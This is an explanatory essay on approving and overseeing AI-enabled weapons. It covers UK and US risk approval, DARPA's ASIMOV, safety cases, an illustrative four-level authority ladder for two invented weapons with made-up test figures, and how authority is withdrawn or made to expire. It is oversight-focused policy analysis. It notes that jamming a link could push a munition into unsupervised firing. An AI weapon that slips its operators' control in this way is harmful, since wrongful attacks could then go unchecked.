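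Teams must define the conditions in which the AI works and limit its behaviour, for instance by area, time or function. They must test it inside those conditions, at their edges and beyond them. A separate team, using its own data, checks the model. After an update, testers must check old abilities as well as new ones. Once the AI is in service, units must monitor its performance and whether its surroundings still match the approved conditions. The ministry concedes that engineers using machine learning often cannot trace a requirement down to the software that fulfils it, and that some applications will be too risky for AI.

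Higher ethical risks require more senior approval. Approval for minor and moderate risks stays within the organisation concerned, while major risks go to a central defence body. Severe and critical risks go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

The rating is based on the risk that remains if safeguards work as intended. This is a weakness for weapons because a team can lower the rating by assuming that the operator will catch most errors, and may never have to defend that assumption to a senior official. The ministry could fix this by requiring trials of the operator before the team rates the weapon.

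JSP 936 is still only partly in force in practice. The ministry called it an "aiming point" because many supporting tools were still in development. Each major defence organisation has since appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. *Supporting Resources*, a page for military AI developers, notes that the toolkit for assessing ethical risk is not public. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use, and that contracts do not yet spell out the monitoring duty. The law firm Burges Salmon describes newer guidance that has suppliers document whole systems as well as individual models. The ministry promised to review the policy at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

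### Measuring ethical difficulty

A weapon can be accurate on average and still fail in the situations that matter most. To address this, the US agency DARPA began a research programme in 2024 called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). It aims to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and whether an autonomous system is ready for it, partly by generating many variations of a simulated scenario.

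The easiest scene for the vehicle hunter might be a lone tank firing its gun. A bus parked beside the tank would make the scene harder, and a crew climbing out with their hands up would make it harder still. Reviewers could then permit the munition to operate only where they expected scenes no harder than those it had passed.

A difficulty scale would be useful even if people disagreed about the exact order, because it would stop a programme from averaging a thousand easy scenes with ten hard ones. But people have to decide what counts as difficult, because simulations can't determine that. The Pentagon's directive and safety standard both predate ASIMOV, so neither makes approval depend on its results.

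### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers break that claim into smaller ones and support each with evidence.

For the base gun, the main claim might be that it can fire under supervision at this base without unacceptable risk. A proof about the software and a test of the barrel's mechanical stops would support the smaller claim that the gun cannot fire into the helicopter's corridor. Trials with real operators would support another smaller claim, that operators stop wrongful shots in time. If the only evidence for that last claim is a training certificate, a reviewer can see the gap at once.

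*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) separates three questions: whether the requirements capture what safety involves, whether the system meets them at first, and whether it continues to meet them. A similar three-part argument is common in UK defence. An American proposal, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), likewise has programmes prepare their claims, establish them and maintain them while the system is in use. Maintenance matters because an update or a new enemy tactic can weaken a claim that was sound a month earlier.

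There is no agreed standard for when a safety case is good enough. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that a lack of objective acceptance criteria was a main finding of workshops on certifying autonomous machines. Two auditors could therefore read the same case and disagree. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts similar, significant disagreement over the most capable general-purpose models. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) notes that enemy action and field conditions can also undermine an argument based only on tests. A safety case is a good way to organise evidence, but reviewers must still set the error limits.

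### A ladder for the two invented weapons

These methods can be combined into a scheme with four levels of authority: advice only, firing after approval, firing under supervision, and firing without supervision. The scheme is based on "graded autonomy", which Wojton and colleagues proposed and *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* endorses. An army gradually raises the risk of the tasks a machine may do unsupervised, as hospitals do with junior doctors.

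The ladder below is an illustration assembled from the sources, not an official scheme, and its numbers are invented. "Planted errors" are false targets that the trainers insert.

**The base gun**

| | Advice only | After approval | Under supervision | Without supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | Labels tracks but cannot fire | Uncrewed aircraft within 1.5 km; never towards the corridor or houses | Same, and only during an alert | Same, for ten minutes, with friendly aircraft grounded or diverted |
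| Test evidence | Error rates in each kind of weather | No shot without approval in any mode; operators block 90 of 100 planted errors | At most 6 wrong orders to fire in 3,000 friendly returns; operators stop 90 of 100 planted errors in time | Same friendly-return record with nobody intervening; trials against a team trying to fool it |
| Operator training | When the labels go wrong | Refusing a bad proposal | Stopping the gun in a raid of twenty drones | Clearing the airspace before leaving the console |
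| Monitoring | Compare labels with what the objects were | Log proposals and refusals | Review every engagement within a day | Review every shot before the next use |
| Responsible official | Unit commander | Base commander | Service acquisition chief, with an independent tester's agreement | The three officials of the senior review |
| Authority ends if | Errors exceed the tested rate | The gun fires without approval | The gun aims into the corridor, or operators miss too many planted errors | A friendly aircraft enters, or nobody can explain a shot |

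**The vehicle hunter**

| | Advice only | After approval | Under supervision | Without supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | Unarmed; marks vehicles for analysts | Any tank an operator approves; no link, no attack | Shows each tank for ten seconds before attacking; one munition per operator; no link, no attack | Tanks only, in a remote 2 km square filmed minutes earlier; ten minutes; no other vehicle within 100 m |
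| Test evidence | Separate error rates for tanks and other objects in each landscape | No attack in 299 link failures; operators reject 90 of 100 planted errors | Same link tests; operators stop 90 of 100 planted errors within ten seconds | No attack on 2,995 civilian vehicles or in 299 staged surrenders; trials against a team trying to fool it |
| Operator training | Which vehicles confuse it | Judging a live picture, including surrender | Stopping an attack under time pressure | Choosing the square and checking that it is empty |
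| Monitoring | Analysts check a sample of labels | Keep the picture behind each decision | Review every attack and every veto | A second drone films each result; review after five launches |
| Responsible official | Brigade commander | Service acquisition chief | The three officials of the senior review | Same three, with a general outside the brigade approving each square |
| Authority ends if | The landscape differs from the tests | It attacks without approval | Operators miss too many planted errors | It attacks a wrong target, leaves the square, or its results go unfilmed |

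At both middle levels, the munition must break off its attack if its communications link fails. Otherwise an enemy could raise the munition's authority from firing after approval to firing without supervision by jamming the link.

The gun is allowed some mistakes with friendly drones because losing a drone costs money but kills no one. Six errors in 3,000 returns would still give 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate is below about 1 in 250. The helicopter needs stronger protection, and it crosses too rarely to test how well the gun recognises it, so engineers block the gun from firing anywhere in the helicopter's corridor.

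If the vehicle hunter passes its test on 2,995 civilian vehicles and the square never holds more than one civilian vehicle, a thousand launches should lead to at most about one wrongful attack on a civilian vehicle. Someone senior should have to accept that figure in writing.

Few weapons need the top level of authority. An operator can nearly always watch the base gun, so the army would gain little by letting it fire alone unless the crew had to take cover. US lawmakers might also keep the munition below the top level, since a June bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would make "continuous and rigorous human oversight" Pentagon policy.

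A weapon should move up a level only if it performs at least as well overall at the new level as at the old one in the same conditions. Reviewers have to count wrongful attacks, missed attackers and people who die because a lawful attack did not happen. This applies the best-alternative standard to every promotion. The weapon must also stay within the error limits, because otherwise a bad enough alternative could justify any result.

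### Taking authority away

An army should not wait for a death before it withdraws a weapon's authority. A proposed Pentagon reporting scheme, described in *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, usefully defines an incident as an event in which an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, operates outside approved guardrails, or performs materially worse. A gun that swings towards the helicopter without firing would count as an incident.

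In 2007 the US Army sent three armed Talon ground robots to Iraq but reportedly never used them because their guns moved when they should not have, Pfaff writes. Because copies of a munition share software, a fault in one should reduce the firing authority of all of them until engineers find the cause.

JSP 936 requires units to take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until someone at the right level has reviewed it. This is usually simple for a munition, which can break off its attack and leave the tank for later. But if a gun starts to require human approval in the middle of a raid, it may let fourteen drones through. Designers should therefore match the response to the fault. If the gun loses the helicopter's position, it can stop firing in that direction and keep defending the others. If it starts shooting at friendly drones, the operator may have to choose between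 losing those drones and losing the gun's protection, and should practise that choice beforehand.

### Does success at one level predict success at the next?

A good record with human approval may be weak evidence of how the weapon will behave without it. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 attacks, 20 of them wrongful, and operators block 18 of those. The army then carries out 982 attacks, of which 2 are wrongful, or 0.2 per cent. If it removes the operators because of that record, the rate rises to 2 per cent.

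Pfaff describes a similar problem in Iraq, where a program recommended convoy routes based on past attacks. One of the most dangerous roads appeared safe in the data because convoys had stopped using it, so there were no recent attacks to record. A convoy followed the program's recommendation to take that road, and American soldiers died in an attack. A weapon can likewise have few recorded incidents because of precautions that the next level of authority removes.

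Armies can avoid part of this problem by recording every proposal, including those that operators refuse. They can also run the software silently alongside human operators and fly trials with the link cut. These methods test target recognition fairly well, but they are weaker on enemy behaviour, because an enemy may not study the munition until it starts attacking on its own. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) raises the further difficulty that AI which plans and acts over many steps may not behave the same way twice or keep matching its old test results.

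Staged release reduces the remaining risk. The brigade could launch five munitions without supervision, film the results, and launch fifty more only if all five were correct. Five successes would prove very little, since a munition that was wrong 45 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of getting all five right. The main benefit is that a serious fault would harm a few people instead of hundreds before anyone noticed.

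### Will war push weapons up the ladder?

An army that is losing will want to skip steps. Ferguson cites a US naval officer who predicted a decade ago that "military necessity" would make full autonomy inevitable. Rivalry adds pressure even in peacetime. As *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* points out, nobody can tell from the outside what a weapon's software can do, so each government may assume the worst about its rivals and rush its own weapons into service. Existing rules allow such shortcuts, since an American official can accept a high risk instead of finishing the safety work.

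One remedy is to make authority expire. An emergency promotion might last 30 days, after which the weapon would automatically return to the lower level unless an official outside the brigade renewed the promotion. Someone would have to justify each renewal with the latest results. The weapon could also require a code from that official, so that a commander under attack could not just change a setting.

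A government can still abolish the expiry date, and tired officials may renew permissions without reading the evidence. Reporting each renewal to lawmakers would make that harder to hide. The paper on just preparation also suggests that governments publish how they test such weapons, but not the technical details, so that rivals have less reason to rush.

It will sometimes be right to give a weapon more authority before it has met the evidence requirement. If rocket launchers are shelling a town and jamming prevents human approval, the army can compensate for thin evidence with tighter limits, such as letting the munition fire only within a single field, for five minutes, and at a launcher that has just fired. When the shelling stops, the munition should again need human approval to fire.
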